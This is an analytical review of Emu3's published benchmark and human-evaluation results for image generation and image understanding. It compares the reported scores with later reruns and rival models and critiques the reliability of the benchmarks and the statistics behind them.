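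The baseline scores have also changed. The preprint lists Show-o at 0.53 on GenEval, far below Emu3's score with rewritten prompts. Both *Show-o2* and Zhang and colleagues list Show-o at 0.68, apparently for a version trained on much more data.

*TorchUMM* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) independently tested fifteen models that handle both text and images, using the publicly released versions and the same software for all. Emu3 scored 80.31 on DPG-Bench, almost exactly what the BAAI team had reported, but its GenEval score of 0.46 was lower than reported. Its GenEval scores for position (0.085) and color attribution (0.095) were about half the preprint's figures.

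Other models' scores also fell in the rerun, some by more than Emu3's, so the drop doesn't mean the BAAI team inflated its score. Janus, which *UniGen* lists at 0.61, got 0.40, and the larger Show-o2 model fell from the 0.76 its developers reported to 0.60. The settings probably explain much of this, and Luo and colleagues caution that different prompting or sampling could change the results. Still, Emu3 came second to last on GenEval among the fifteen models. Ovis-U1, a 2025 model less than half its size, came first with 0.90.

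Both papers also tested Emu3 on WISE, a newer benchmark whose prompts require background knowledge about subjects such as culture, biology and physics. A prompt may describe something without naming it, so the model has to work out what to draw. Zhang and colleagues list Emu3 at 0.39 and SDXL at 0.43, on a scale from 0 to 1. Most of the difference comes from the cultural prompts, where Emu3 scores 0.34 and SDXL 0.43. Luo and colleagues got an overall score of 0.34 for Emu3.

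On this test, Emu3 is no better than SDXL at using world knowledge to generate images. This is disappointing for the idea of a single model, because one might expect Emu3 to benefit from training on a large body of text, whereas SDXL processes language only through its text encoders.

### The comparison with FLUX.1-dev

Zhidx reported that the published version places Emu3 close to FLUX.1-dev, an open diffusion model from August 2024. The preprint doesn't include FLUX.1-dev, so the claim can't come from there. The scores in later papers put FLUX.1-dev ahead on every test that both models have taken:

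| Test | Emu3 | FLUX.1-dev |
|---|---|---|
| GenEval, original prompts | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| GenEval, rewritten prompts | 0.66 | 0.80 |
| DPG-Bench | 80.60 | 83.84 |
| WISE | 0.39 | 0.50 |

The GenEval figures for FLUX.1-dev come from Kamath and colleagues. The DPG-Bench and WISE figures come from Zhang and colleagues, whose GenEval score with rewritten prompts is slightly higher, at 0.82.

Emu3 and FLUX.1-dev are close on DPG-Bench, where their scores differ by about three points. On GenEval, they look close only if Emu3 uses a rewriter and FLUX.1-dev doesn't, which gives 0.66 against 0.63. The public scores for the 2024 model therefore don't support the Nature version's statement that the two are close as a general claim. The statement could still be true if it relies on human ratings, another test or a better version of Emu3 than the one in the preprint.

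### How well the tests have aged

The software that scores these tests makes errors, and on GenEval they have grown over time. Kamath and colleagues collected more than 23,000 human judgments of GenEval images from eight models. With the original prompts, the automatic score was lower than the human score by 3 points for SDXL, 5 for SD3-medium, 10 for FLUX.1-dev and almost 18 for Gemini 2.5 Flash Image. GenEval's object detector was trained on COCO photographs, in which a dining table usually has chairs or people around it. When a newer model generates a correct table in another style, the detector may miss it.

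The study didn't include Emu3, so the size of the error in Emu3's score is unknown. If it is similar to the error for other 2024 models, people would judge Emu3's pictures somewhat more favorably than the 0.54 suggests, and perhaps put it ahead of SDXL. The same correction would also raise the scores of SD3 and FLUX.1-dev, so Emu3 wouldn't necessarily catch up with them.

More recent results in *EPIC* (2026) support the same conclusion. GenEval marked 227 pictures from one image system as wrong, but GPT-5.5 re-examined them and accepted 190 (84%). Nobody re-examined the pictures that GenEval had passed, and GPT-5.5 also makes errors. Still, the result suggests that for a strong model, most of the remaining "failures" can be the detector's mistakes.

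*SANEval* (2026) reports almost no correlation with human ratings for either GenEval (−0.03) or T2I-CompBench++ (−0.02). The paper promotes a rival benchmark, but that benchmark's correlation was only 0.22, so noise in the human ratings may be part of the problem.

DPG-Bench has drawn criticism too. *DynEval* (2026) gives examples in which DPG-Bench's scoring misjudges what a picture shows. *BLIP3-o* (2025), which presents another model for both text and images, says that the benchmark's automatic scoring can be unreliable and adds a human study. That model had done worse on DPG-Bench than on other tests, which gave its developers a reason to doubt the benchmark. Even so, Emu3's best result comes from a test whose scoring is open to question.

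These problems limit what small score differences can show, but they matter little for larger ones, such as SD3's lead of 0.20 over Emu3 on GenEval with the original prompts. An error that lowers the scores of newer and better models most would tend to shrink such a lead.

### Leading image generators in 2026

By the time the Nature article came out, the best models were scoring near the maximum on these tests. Kamath and colleagues report that people judged about 97% of the pictures Gemini 2.5 Flash Image made from rewritten GenEval prompts to be correct. In tables Zhang and colleagues published the same month as the Nature article, the diffusion model Qwen-Image scored 0.87 on GenEval and 88.32 on DPG-Bench. OpenAI's GPT Image 1 scored 0.80 on WISE, about twice Emu3's score.

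Emu3's successor, Emu3.5, also uses next-token prediction and nearly matches Qwen-Image in the same tables, scoring 0.86 on GenEval with a rewriter and 88.26 on DPG-Bench. Next-token prediction therefore doesn't explain the full gap between Emu3 and the specialized models.

Researchers have responded with harder tests. Kamath and colleagues wrote prompts that combine up to ten elements, such as several objects with their own numbers, colors and positions. The best of the eight models they tested got every element right in only 36% of its pictures. Hu and colleagues made an even harder test, GenOlympiad, in which a picture has to meet every condition exactly. Google's Nano Banana Pro leads the image models with 23.9 out of 100, followed by ByteDance's Seedream 5.0 Pro with 15.1 and GPT-Image-2.5 with 14.9.

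GPT-6 Astra, a general model that writes a program to draw the picture, beats them all with 40.5, though its pictures are less pleasing to look at. Hu and colleagues didn't test Emu3, but FLUX.1-dev, which is ahead of Emu3 on all the older tests, scored 3.5.

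## Image generation judged by people

*Emu3* bases its headline comparison of Emu3 and SDXL, shown in the opening chart, on people's ratings from a small study rather than on automatic tests. The BAAI team uses the same study to claim that Emu3 is level with two commercial systems, DALL-E 3 and Midjourney 5.2.

### The study

The team collected 100 varied prompts from users. For each prompt, three people independently judged how good the pictures looked and how well they followed the prompt, and the team combined the two into one weighted score. Emu3 scored higher than SDXL and "on par with" DALL-E 3 and Midjourney 5.2. The preprint's text gives this ranking but not the scores.

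The human evaluation used both English and Chinese prompts. SDXL's text encoders were trained mainly on English captions, so untranslated Chinese prompts would put it at a disadvantage. The main comparison avoids this problem by using only the English results.

The preprint omits several details that could change the result. It doesn't give the weight of each criterion in the overall score, and if looks counted for most of it, a model whose pictures are attractive but don't match the prompt would score higher. It also doesn't state whether the voters knew which model had made each picture, how often they agreed, or whether they compared pictures side by side or rated them one at a time. It's unclear whether Emu3 was used with a prompt rewriter, and whether the version tested was the basic model or the preference-trained Emu3-DPO.

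Gaps like these are common. For *Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text-to-Image Generation*, Otani, Togashi and colleagues (2023) reviewed 37 papers on image generation and found that only 20 included a human evaluation. Just four of those gave the number of ratings per picture, and none reported how well the raters agreed. By that standard, the Emu3 study is better documented than most, since the team gives the number of prompts and voters.

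Readers can't tell how noisy the Emu3 voters' answers were without knowing the questions, because a questionnaire's wording can affect how much raters agree. Otani and colleagues tested two versions of a questionnaire on 200 pictures, one with vague labels for its five-point scales and one that described each option more precisely. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. For how well the picture matched the text, alpha was 0.07 with the vague labels and 0.26 with the precise ones. For how real the picture looked, it rose from 0.18 to 0.39.

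### What 100 prompts can show

Suppose, as an illustration, that voters chose between two pictures for each prompt, and that model A won 55 of the 100 prompts. The standard error of that win rate is

√(0.55 × 0.45 / 100) ≈ 0.05

or about 5 points. The 95% confidence interval therefore runs from about 45% to 65%, which includes a tie. Model A would need to win about 60 prompts before chance became an unlikely explanation. To distinguish a true 55% from a tie fairly reliably (four times out of five), the team would need nearly 800 prompts.

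Using three voters per prompt adds less precision than 300 independent votes would, because three people looking at the same failed picture will tend to agree that it failed. Even with independent votes, the interval would run from about 49% to 61%.

The real study used a weighted score, so these figures don't apply to it directly, but the same difficulty has also come up in experiments with ratings. Otani and colleagues had people rate pictures from four older models for 1,000 captions, then repeatedly drew smaller samples to see whether the ranking held. In one passage they report that a stable ranking needs more than 100 prompts, and in another, more than 500. Their four models had widely spread average realism scores, from 1.77 to 3.09 out of 5, and models with closer scores would need more prompts.

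They also tested how the number of raters affects the results, by collecting 60 ratings for each of 26 pictures. With only a few ratings per picture, Stable Diffusion sometimes scored higher than real photographs for matching the caption. In *Skill-Aligned Annotation for Reliable Evaluation in Text-to-Image Generation* (2026), reliability leveled off at four to five annotators, so the BAAI team's three were slightly too few.

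Results from much larger samples suggest how small the real differences can be. Rapidata, a company that collects human ratings, publishes a leaderboard of six image models with between about 770,000 and 1.4 million comparisons for each. Emu3 isn't among them, but both of the commercial systems from the BAAI study are:

| Model | Win rate | Strength score |
|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1 Pro | 54% | 1,135 |
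| FLUX1.1 Pro | 52% | 1,084 |
| Imagen 3 | 50% | 1,020 |
| DALL-E 3 | 49% | 950 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 49% | 938 |
| Midjourney 5.2 | 47% | 890 |

The strength scores come from the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that A beats B with probability

s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

where s is a model's strength. By this formula, FLUX.1 Pro would beat Midjourney 5.2 in about 56% of direct comparisons. A study with 100 prompts would often fail to separate even these two, the top and bottom of the list. Telling DALL-E 3 from Midjourney 5.2 four times out of five would take roughly 7,400 prompts, since DALL-E 3 would win only about 51.6% of the time.

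Without a margin of error, "on par" is a weak finding. It is consistent with Emu3 being equal to Midjourney 5.2, noticeably worse, or as good as FLUX.1 Pro. A large enough lead shows up even in a small sample, so if Emu3's lead over SDXL was equivalent to winning 70 prompts out of 100, the missing margin of error hardly matters there.

Samples of 100 prompts were normal when the team did this work. *Adversarial Diffusion Distillation* (2023), which introduced a faster kind of diffusion model, also used 100 for its human ratings. Some later studies are far more thorough. *From Structural Feedback to Prompt Policies* (2026), which presents a prompt rewriter, had 15 annotators compare pictures for 2,000 prompts from each of three collections. The interface hid the method names and randomized which picture was on the left. Annotators judged looks and faithfulness to the prompt separately, and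 could declare a tie. With 2,000 prompts, the standard error of a win rate near 50% is about 1 percentage point.

### Direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of outputs in which people preferred one to the other. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) introduced the method for language models. DPO doesn't need a separate reward model. At the time, developers usually trained one to predict people's choices, then used reinforcement learning to make the language model produce outputs with high predicted rewards.

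It starts from the same Bradley–Terry formula and writes each output's strength as eʳ, where r is its reward. The probability that people prefer output w (the winner) to output l (the loser) is then σ(r(w) − r(l)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a probability.

Developers want high rewards, but they don't want the model to drift too far from its starting point, the reference model. If β sets the penalty for drifting, the best possible model gives each output y the probability

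π(y) = π_ref(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z

where π_ref is the reference model's probability and Z makes the probabilities for a given prompt add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

r(y) = β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z

Z is the same for both outputs, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. What remains contains only probabilities that the two models can compute, and the loss for one pair is

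L = − log σ( β [ log(π(w)/π_ref(w)) − log(π(l)/π_ref(l)) ] )

At the start, the model and its reference are identical, so the bracket is 0, σ is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. Suppose β is 0.1 and training raises the winner's log probability by 5 and lowers the loser's by 5. The bracket becomes 10, σ rises to 0.73 and the loss falls to 0.31. Pairs that the model still ranks incorrectly have the most influence on training. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weighting, a model could degenerate.

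The method carries over to Emu3 with little change because Emu3 represents a picture as a string of tokens, and the probability of the picture is the product of its token probabilities. A 720×720 picture has 90 × 90 = 8,100 tokens, so raising its log probability by 5 means raising each token's log probability by about 0.0006 on average.

Before DPO, the BAAI team fine-tuned Emu3 on pictures selected with three automatic scores that predict what people like: HPSv2.1, MPS and the LAION aesthetics score. The fine-tuned model then made 8 to 10 pictures for each prompt in a set collected from users. Three voters scored the pictures for appeal and fit to the prompt, and the team kept only the best and the worst for each prompt.

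The team stored the original tokens of these pictures because turning a picture into pixels and back can produce different tokens, and the model would then have learned from sequences it hadn't generated. They also added the ordinary next-token loss to the DPO loss. This probably helps because the DPO loss depends only on the gap between the two pictures' probabilities, so it can fall even when the preferred picture becomes less likely, as long as the rejected one's probability drops faster.

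The voting for DPO and the human evaluation both used three voters, prompts from users and the same two criteria. If the evaluation used Emu3-DPO, the team had trained the model for almost exactly what the voters would judge, and a win over SDXL would partly reflect that training, not only the difference between next-token prediction and diffusion. Such training is legitimate if the prompts were different, and the commercial rivals may have had similar training.

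### Scores before and after DPO

In *Emu3*, people rated the pictures higher after DPO, but six of these seven automatic scores got worse:

| Test | Emu3 | Emu3-DPO |
|---|---|---|
| FID, similarity to real photographs (lower is better) | 12.8 | 19.3 |
| GenEval, short prompts | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| GenEval, rewritten prompts | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| T2I-CompBench color, original prompts | 0.611 | 0.551 |
| T2I-CompBench shape, original prompts | 0.473 | 0.464 |
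| T2I-CompBench texture, original prompts | 0.618 | 0.548 |
| DPG-Bench, long prompts | 80.60 | 81.60 |

The team calls the decline slight and attributes it to the preference data's emphasis on beauty. That explanation is convincing for FID, because SDXL also had a worse FID than two earlier Stable Diffusion models even though people clearly preferred its pictures. *SDXL* also cites earlier work in which FID on COCO photographs got worse as pictures became more attractive.

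It explains the other declines less well. The GenEval drop of 0.02 could be chance, but the losses on T2I-CompBench are larger, at 0.06 for color and 0.07 for texture. GenEval's color attribution score also fell, from 0.45 to 0.40 with rewritten prompts and from 0.21 to 0.16 without them. On DPG-Bench, the score for objects' attributes slipped from 86.84 to 86.33 while the overall score rose. The loss is probably real, since Emu3-DPO was a little worse at giving objects the right properties on three tests with different scoring software. Voters who liked a picture overall may not have minded a wrong texture.

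Resolution is another possible cause. The basic model produced 512×512 pictures, while Emu3-DPO produced 720×720 pictures, with about twice as many pixels. The appendix gives these sizes for all of the text-to-image evaluations, which would include the human one. People may have preferred the later pictures partly because they were sharper. Otani and colleagues note that resizing can also change FID considerably without making a picture look much worse. The team didn't test the two versions at the same size, so it's unclear how much of either change came from DPO.

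### How well automatic scores match people's judgments

Human ratings and automatic metrics also disagree about models other than Emu3. When Otani and colleagues compared four models, FID ranked CogView2 first, while people ranked it third for realism and Stable Diffusion first. CLIPScore, which measures how well an image fits its caption, scored two of the models higher than real photographs with their own captions. CLIP-based scores may therefore no longer distinguish good models from one another, which weakens the claim that Emu3 outperforms SDXL on MSCOCO-30K.

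GenEval can also rank models in the wrong order. In the study by Kamath and colleagues, three annotators answered separate questions about each picture's fit to the prompt and its quality, so that an attractive but wrong picture wouldn't be counted as correct. With rewritten prompts, FLUX.1-dev and SD3-medium scored almost the same on GenEval, but people judged 95% of FLUX.1-dev's pictures correct, compared with 86% of SD3-medium's. With the original prompts, Gemini 2.5 Flash Image scored lower than Bagel on GenEval, although people rated it higher.

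Scores trained on human preferences do better in some studies. In *MARBLE* (2026), HPSv2.1 correlated more strongly with human ratings than any other automatic score tested. But *MIBE* (2026) reports that HPSv2.1 and eleven other standard scores agreed only weakly with human judgments on pictures with several specified subjects. How well a score works seems to depend heavily on the task. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) compared automatic scores with human ratings on T2I-CompBench++ and found no score that was best for all kinds of prompt. Scores that measure only a picture's beauty were consistently weak there, as expected on a test of following instructions.

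Preference scores also reflect some of people's biases. *Guidance Matters* (2026) points out that people like colorful pictures, so scores trained on their choices are higher for bright, saturated ones. Strong classifier-free guidance produces such pictures and can raise the score without improving them. The BAAI team also used HPSv2.1 to choose Emu3's fine-tuning pictures, so a high HPSv2.1 score for Emu3 would partly show that the selection had worked.

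The newest judges are large models that grade pictures in detail. The judge in *LMM4LMM* (2025) had a rank correlation with human ratings of 0.89 for visual quality and 0.90 for fit to the prompt, where 1 would mean an identical order. *Beyond Basic Generation*, from Alibaba's Tongyi Lab, reports 0.92 for a judge that grades each picture on 56 points. Each judge's developers measured these correlations themselves, and the figures could be lower for pictures from an unusual model such as Emu3.

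BAAI has since used automated judging as well. Cui and colleagues report automated win rates for Emu3.5 against Google's Nano Banana on output that mixes text and pictures. The same approach could settle much of the uncertainty about the 2024 study, at least for the comparison with SDXL. Emu3 and SDXL are both open, so anyone could generate pictures for several thousand prompts at a single resolution, grade them automatically and have people check a sample.

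## Answering questions about images

Emu3 and LLaVA-1.6 have almost the same average score on questions about images. Emu3 is much better at reading charts and printed text, while LLaVA-1.6 is better at most other questions. Stronger encoder-based models were already available when the BAAI team posted the preprint, and they beat Emu3 on nearly every test the models share.

*Emu3*'s headline chart compares Emu3 with the version of LLaVA-1.6 that uses Vicuna-7B, a 7-billion-parameter language model. LLaVA's developers also released versions with larger language models, up to 34 billion parameters, but the BAAI team didn't include them. The Emu3 model in this comparison had separate post-training for answering questions.

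### The twelve benchmarks

Four of the twelve benchmarks behind the headline average mainly test reading. OCRBench covers many kinds of printed and handwritten text. TextVQA has questions about signs and labels in photographs, ChartQA about charts, and AI2D about school science diagrams.

Six of the benchmarks contain more general questions. VQAv2 and GQA have short questions about everyday photographs, and RealWorldQA has practical questions about real scenes. SEED-Bench and MMBench use multiple-choice questions to test a range of skills. MM-Vet has open-ended questions that often require several skills at once, such as reading a price list and adding up the bill.

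POPE tests for hallucination, which here means reporting objects that aren't in the picture. Its yes-or-no questions are about whether an object is present, so a model that guesses gets about half of them right. MMMU tests expert knowledge with university-level problems that include figures.

OCRBench gives a score out of 1,000, so the table divides it by 10 to match the others.

| Test | Type | Emu3 | LLaVA-1.6 | Difference |
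|---|---|---|---|---|
| OCRBench | Reading | 68.7 | 53.2 | +15.5 |
| ChartQA | Reading | 68.6 | 54.8 | +13.8 |
| AI2D | Reading | 70.0 | 66.6 | +3.4 |
| TextVQA | Reading | 64.7 | 64.9 | −0.2 |
| SEED-Bench | General | 68.2 | 64.7 | +3.5 |
| RealWorldQA | General | 57.4 | 57.8 | −0.4 |
| GQA | General | 60.3 | 64.2 | −3.9 |
| VQAv2 | General | 75.1 | 81.8 | −6.7 |
| MM-Vet | General | 37.2 | 43.9 | −6.7 |
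| MMBench | General | 58.5 | 67.4 | −8.9 |
| POPE | Hallucination | 85.2 | 86.5 | −1.3 |
| MMMU | Expert knowledge | 31.6 | 35.1 | −3.5 |
| Average | | 62.1 | 61.7 | +0.4 |

Emu3 leads LLaVA-1.6 on four tests and trails it on eight, but its average is slightly higher because two of its leads are very large. Emu3 averages 68.0 to LLaVA-1.6's 59.9 on the four reading tests, and 59.5 to 63.3 on the six general ones.

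A lead of 0.4 points is too small to mean much. The part of MMMU that developers normally use has 900 questions, according to *LMMs-Eval* (2024), which describes a toolkit for running these tests. With 900 questions, the 95% margin of error on the difference between the two MMMU scores is about 4.4 points, treating the two results as independent. An error that large on MMMU alone could move the twelve-test average by nearly 0.4 points. The gaps on MMBench and ChartQA, which have 4,377 and 2,500 questions, are far too large to be due to chance.

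Emu3 also does worse on some tests than LLaVA-1.5, which came out in October 2023, almost a year before the Emu3 preprint. LLaVA-1.5 scores higher on MMBench (64.3), MMMU (35.3), VQAv2 (78.5), GQA (62.0) and POPE (85.9). LLaVA-1.5's average across the twelve tests is only 52.2, mostly because it was poor at reading text and charts. If "comparable" means within 9.5 points, the gap between the averages of LLaVA-1.5 and LLaVA-1.6, then Emu3 is easily comparable to LLaVA-1.6 on average. But Emu3 is no better than LLaVA-1.5 at answering questions about ordinary photographs.

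### How the choice of tests changes the average

Without OCRBench and ChartQA, Emu3 averages 60.8 and LLaVA-1.6 averages 63.3. The headline lead therefore depends on two reading tests out of twelve.

This doesn't mean the BAAI team chose tests to make Emu3 look good. The full table in the preprint has three more tests that the headline average leaves out, and Emu3 leads on all of them:

| Test | Emu3 | LLaVA-1.6 |
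|---|---|---|
| ScienceQA, school science questions | 89.2 | 70.2 |
| DocVQA, scanned documents | 76.3 | 74.4 |
| InfoVQA, infographics | 43.8 | 37.1 |

With these added, Emu3 averages 63.7 and LLaVA-1.6 averages 61.5. The team could have reported a larger lead by using all fifteen.

The average also depends on how many tests there are of each type. If the four types in the first table are weighted equally, instead of the twelve tests, Emu3 averages 61.1 and LLaVA-1.6 averages 61.2. No weighting is obviously correct, and most reasonable ones put the two models within two or three points of each other. The averages support calling the models "comparable", but not saying that one "outperforms" the other.

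### A questionable SEED-Bench score

One of LLaVA-1.6's scores in the table is probably wrong. The BAAI team gives the model 64.7 on the image part of SEED-Bench, which also has video questions, but LLaVA's developers had published 70.2 for the same model on that part.

The 64.7 may be a score for the whole test. *MM1* (2024), Apple's study of image-and-text models, lists Qwen-VL-Chat, another encoder-based model, at 58.2 on the whole test and 65.4 on the image part. The preprint puts the 58.2 in its image column. Models in the Apple study typically score about six or seven points higher on the images, which is only slightly more than the difference between 64.7 and 70.2.

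If LLaVA-1.6's score is 70.2 instead of 64.7, its average across the twelve tests rises to 62.2 and Emu3 no longer leads. Emu3 would then be ahead on three of the twelve tests, all about text, charts or diagrams. LLaVA's developers also published a slightly higher MMMU score, 35.8, which would bring LLaVA-1.6's average to 62.3.

This correction assumes that Emu3's score of 68.2 is for the image part of the test, as the BAAI team labels it. *Show-o2* lists the same score under the whole test. If *Show-o2*'s label is right, 68.2 against 64.7 is a fair comparison and Emu3 keeps its small lead. Either way, the two averages differ by less than half a point.

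### Training images the models had already seen

An asterisk in the preprint's table marks a model that had trained on images from a benchmark's own dataset. Among the twelve headline tests, Emu3 and LLaVA-1.6 have asterisks on the same four (VQAv2, GQA, ChartQA and AI2D), so the asterisks don't show an advantage for either model in the headline average. They differ only on ScienceQA and InfoVQA, which are marked for Emu3 but not for LLaVA-1.6. These two tests account for most of Emu3's larger lead across all fifteen. Without them, Emu3 averages 63.2 and LLaVA-1.6 averages 62.7, or 63.1 with the higher SEED-Bench score.

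Emu3's ScienceQA result probably owes a lot to training on the benchmark's own questions. Emu3 scores 89.2 on ScienceQA, compared with 81.8 for the 34-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.6, but on MMMU, which has university-level problems, it scores 31.6 to LLaVA-1.6's 51.1. Better knowledge of school science would be an odd explanation for Emu3's lead on ScienceQA when it trails so far on MMMU.

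An asterisk doesn't show how much a benchmark overlaps with a model's training data. *LMMs-Eval* compares the test images with LLaVA-1.6's training data and finds identical or similar pictures for 69% of ChartQA, 46% of VQAv2 and 36% of DocVQA. The figure is only 6% for AI2D, which the preprint also marks with an asterisk. POPE has no asterisk, but 42% of its images overlap with LLaVA-1.6's training data because both use photographs from COCO. *LMMs-Eval* notes that a similar picture isn't always a leak, since two charts can look alike but contain different numbers.

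There is no such count for Emu3, and its asterisks may be incomplete. LLaVA's developers removed a captioning dataset called TextCaps from LLaVA-1.6's training data because it shares training images with TextVQA. Emu3's instruction data came from a larger collection that includes TextCaps, but the BAAI team used only part of that collection, so Emu3 may or may not have trained on TextCaps.

Earlier exposure doesn't by itself explain Emu3's lead on charts. LLaVA-1.6 had also trained on ChartQA and still scored 14 points lower.

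### Why Emu3 reads charts well

Image resolution is a likely reason. During instruction tuning, the BAAI team kept images at up to about 1024×1024 pixels, which the vision tokenizer turns into as many as

(1024/8)² = 16,384 tokens

LLaVA-1.6 takes images of up to 672×672 pixels, or 2,880 tokens. With more pixels, each letter covers more patches, so the detail the tokenizer loses matters less. Emu3's OCRBench score is the highest in the preprint's table, which suggests that tokenization hinders reading less than it might seem. But each answer takes more computation, because the model has to process the extra tokens first.

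Other models also improve with resolution. In *MM1*, raising the image size from 336 to 1,344 pixels on a side improved the average score by a relative 15%. Scores fell slightly with very large images, perhaps because many test images were smaller and had to be enlarged.

Training data also affects scores. LLaVA-1.5 and LLaVA-1.6 use Vicuna models of the same size, but LLaVA-1.6 accepts larger images and was trained on more documents and charts. Its ChartQA score is three times as high (54.8 against 18.2), and its OCRBench score is 53.2 against 31.8. On MMMU, their scores are almost identical, at 35.3 for LLaVA-1.5 and 35.1 for LLaVA-1.6.

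The two tests behind Emu3's headline lead are very sensitive to resolution and training data. Emu3 had an advantage in both, because its instruction data came from LLaVA-OneVision, a successor to LLaVA-1.6 released in August 2024. A user who needs to read a chart benefits whatever the cause, but the comparison is a weak test of next-token prediction against a pretrained encoder, since an encoder-based model could use the same data and larger images.

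Emu3 may be weak on general and expert questions for a different reason. It had to learn language from scratch alongside images and video, while LLaVA-1.6 started with a pretrained language model. With the same image encoder, increasing LLaVA's language model from 7 to 34 billion parameters raised its MMMU score from 35.8 to 51.1 and its MMBench score from 67.4 to 79.3. Much of the performance on these two tests therefore seems to come from the language model.

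### Encoder-free rivals

The BAAI team's clearest claim about image understanding is that Emu3 beats other models without a pretrained image encoder. The preprint compares it with four:

| Test | Emu3 | EVE, 7B | Fuyu, 8B | Show-o, 1.3B | Chameleon, 34B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQAv2 | 75.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 | 59.3 | 69.6 |
| POPE | 85.2 | 85.0 | 74.1 | 73.8 | – |
| MM-Vet | 37.2 | 25.7 | 21.4 | – | – |
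| MMBench | 58.5 | 52.3 | 10.7 | – | – |
| MMMU | 31.6 | – | 27.9 | 25.1 | – |

Emu3 beats Fuyu on all six tests they share, Show-o on all four, and the 34-billion-parameter Chameleon on the only one listed for it. These comparisons aren't equally informative, because Show-o is much smaller than Emu3, and Fuyu's MMBench score is so low that it may reflect trouble with the answer format.

Chameleon is the model most similar to Emu3, because it also turns images into tokens and learns to predict them without starting from a pretrained language model. *EVEv2* (Diao, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists more scores for Chameleon's 7-billion-parameter version, which gets 31.1 on MMBench, 2.9 on ChartQA and 4.8 on TextVQA. Emu3 was a large improvement on this earlier model.

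EVE is the strongest of the four, and some of the same researchers worked on both it and Emu3. EVE beats Emu3 on VQAv2 and GQA, is about level with it on POPE, and trails on the other five tests that the preprint lists for both. Its SEED-Bench score of 56.8 seems to have the same problem as LLaVA-1.6's, since Diao and colleagues list 64.6 for the image part. That is still below Emu3's 68.2. They also list an MMMU score of 32.6 for EVE, one point above Emu3's.

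EVE, Fuyu and Show-o all start from pretrained language models, Vicuna-7B in EVE's case. Emu3 does better on most tests without one, which supports the team's claim. However, *Unveiling Encoder-Free Vision-Language Models* (2024), which introduced EVE, reports that long training on image–text data somewhat weakened EVE's language skills and its ability to follow instructions, so starting from a language model isn't purely an advantage.

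Unlike the Emu3 preprint, *Show-o* also compares its model with one that uses the same small language model, Phi-1.5, but can only answer questions. That second model has an image encoder and was trained with LLaVA's method, while Show-o can also generate images. The two scored similarly on all the measures used. This is better evidence of whether combining the two tasks in one model lowers scores than Emu3's comparison with LLaVA-1.6, where the language model, data and image size all differ. But both models in the *Show-o* comparison are small, and Show-o, unlike Emu3, generates images with a form of diffusion.

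### Stronger models available in September 2024

The nine encoder-based models in the preprint's table are mostly from 2023, and LLaVA-1.6 is generally the strongest. By the time the BAAI team posted the preprint, several newer models of similar or smaller size were available.

The most obvious omission is LLaVA-OneVision. The BAAI team used its instruction data and cited its paper, but didn't include its scores. Diao and colleagues later put it in one table with Emu3, along with two other encoder-based models from before September 2024:

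| Test | Emu3, 8B | LLaVA-1.6, 7B | InternVL-1.5, 2.2B | Cambrian, 7B | LLaVA-OneVision, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU | 31.6 | 35.1 | 34.6 | 42.7 | 47.3 |
| MMBench | 58.5 | 67.4 | 70.9 | 75.9 | 81.7 |
| MM-Vet | 37.2 | 43.9 | 39.3 | – | 58.8 |
| SEED-Bench, images | 68.2 | 64.7 | 69.8 | 74.7 | 74.8 |
| RealWorldQA | 57.4 | 57.8 | – | 64.2 | 65.5 |
| ChartQA | 68.6 | 54.8 | 74.8 | 73.3 | 78.8 |
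| AI2D | 70.0 | 66.6 | 69.8 | 73.0 | 81.6 |
| ScienceQA | 89.2 | 70.2 | 84.9 | 80.4 | 96.6 |

LLaVA-OneVision beats Emu3 on all eight tests, by an average of 13 points. It leads by 10 points even on ChartQA, where Emu3 had one of its best results against LLaVA-1.6. Cambrian beats Emu3 on eight of the nine tests they share, all except ScienceQA.

InternVL-1.5 is in some ways the most informative comparison because the version compared here has little more than a quarter of Emu3's parameters, yet scores higher on eight of the eleven tests they share. Emu3 leads only on ScienceQA, OCRBench and, by 0.2 points, AI2D. The preprint cites the paper that introduced InternVL-1.5, but its table instead includes an older InternVL model, with scores for only four tests.

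Apple's *MM1* came out in March 2024, six months before the Emu3 preprint. Its 3-billion-parameter chat model scores higher than Emu3 on seven of the eight tests reported for both, with 67.8 on MMBench and 71.9 on TextVQA. Emu3 scores higher only on ScienceQA.

Large commercial models were further ahead on most tests. In the scores that LLaVA's developers collected in January 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4V got 56.8 on MMMU, 75.8 on MMBench and 67.6 on MM-Vet. On VQAv2, however, its 77.2 was only two points above Emu3's score and below even LLaVA-1.5's. VQAv2 expects very short answers in a particular style, so training on its questions probably helps more than general ability does. For this reason, Emu3's 6.7-point gap behind LLaVA-1.6 on VQAv2 may matter less than the similar gap on MM-Vet.

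The BAAI team had some reason to compare Emu3 with LLaVA-1.6, which was popular and open and had a language model close to Emu3 in size. But LLaVA-1.6 was a generation behind. In May 2024, its developers had already suggested that stronger open language models, such as Llama 3 and Qwen-1.5, could improve on their January release. Emu3's "comparable" results met the standard of early 2024 but were well below those of the best specialist model of similar size.

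LLaVA-OneVision's lead over Emu3 doesn't show how much of the gap comes from the image encoder. Emu3 trained on only a sample of LLaVA-OneVision's instruction data, and LLaVA-OneVision also had a newer pretrained language model and an encoder trained on billions of image–text pairs. More training on questions and answers might have closed part of the gap. Emu3's wins over LLaVA-1.6 call for the same caution because LLaVA-1.6 had a smaller, older set of instruction data.

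### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Diao and colleagues published EVEv2, an encoder-free successor to EVE, in February 2025. It beats Emu3 on all twelve tests they share, averaging 68.4 to Emu3's 63.3. It leads by about eight points on MMMU, MMBench and MM-Vet, but by only 1.5 on OCRBench. It uses far fewer patches per image than Emu3, at most 2,500.

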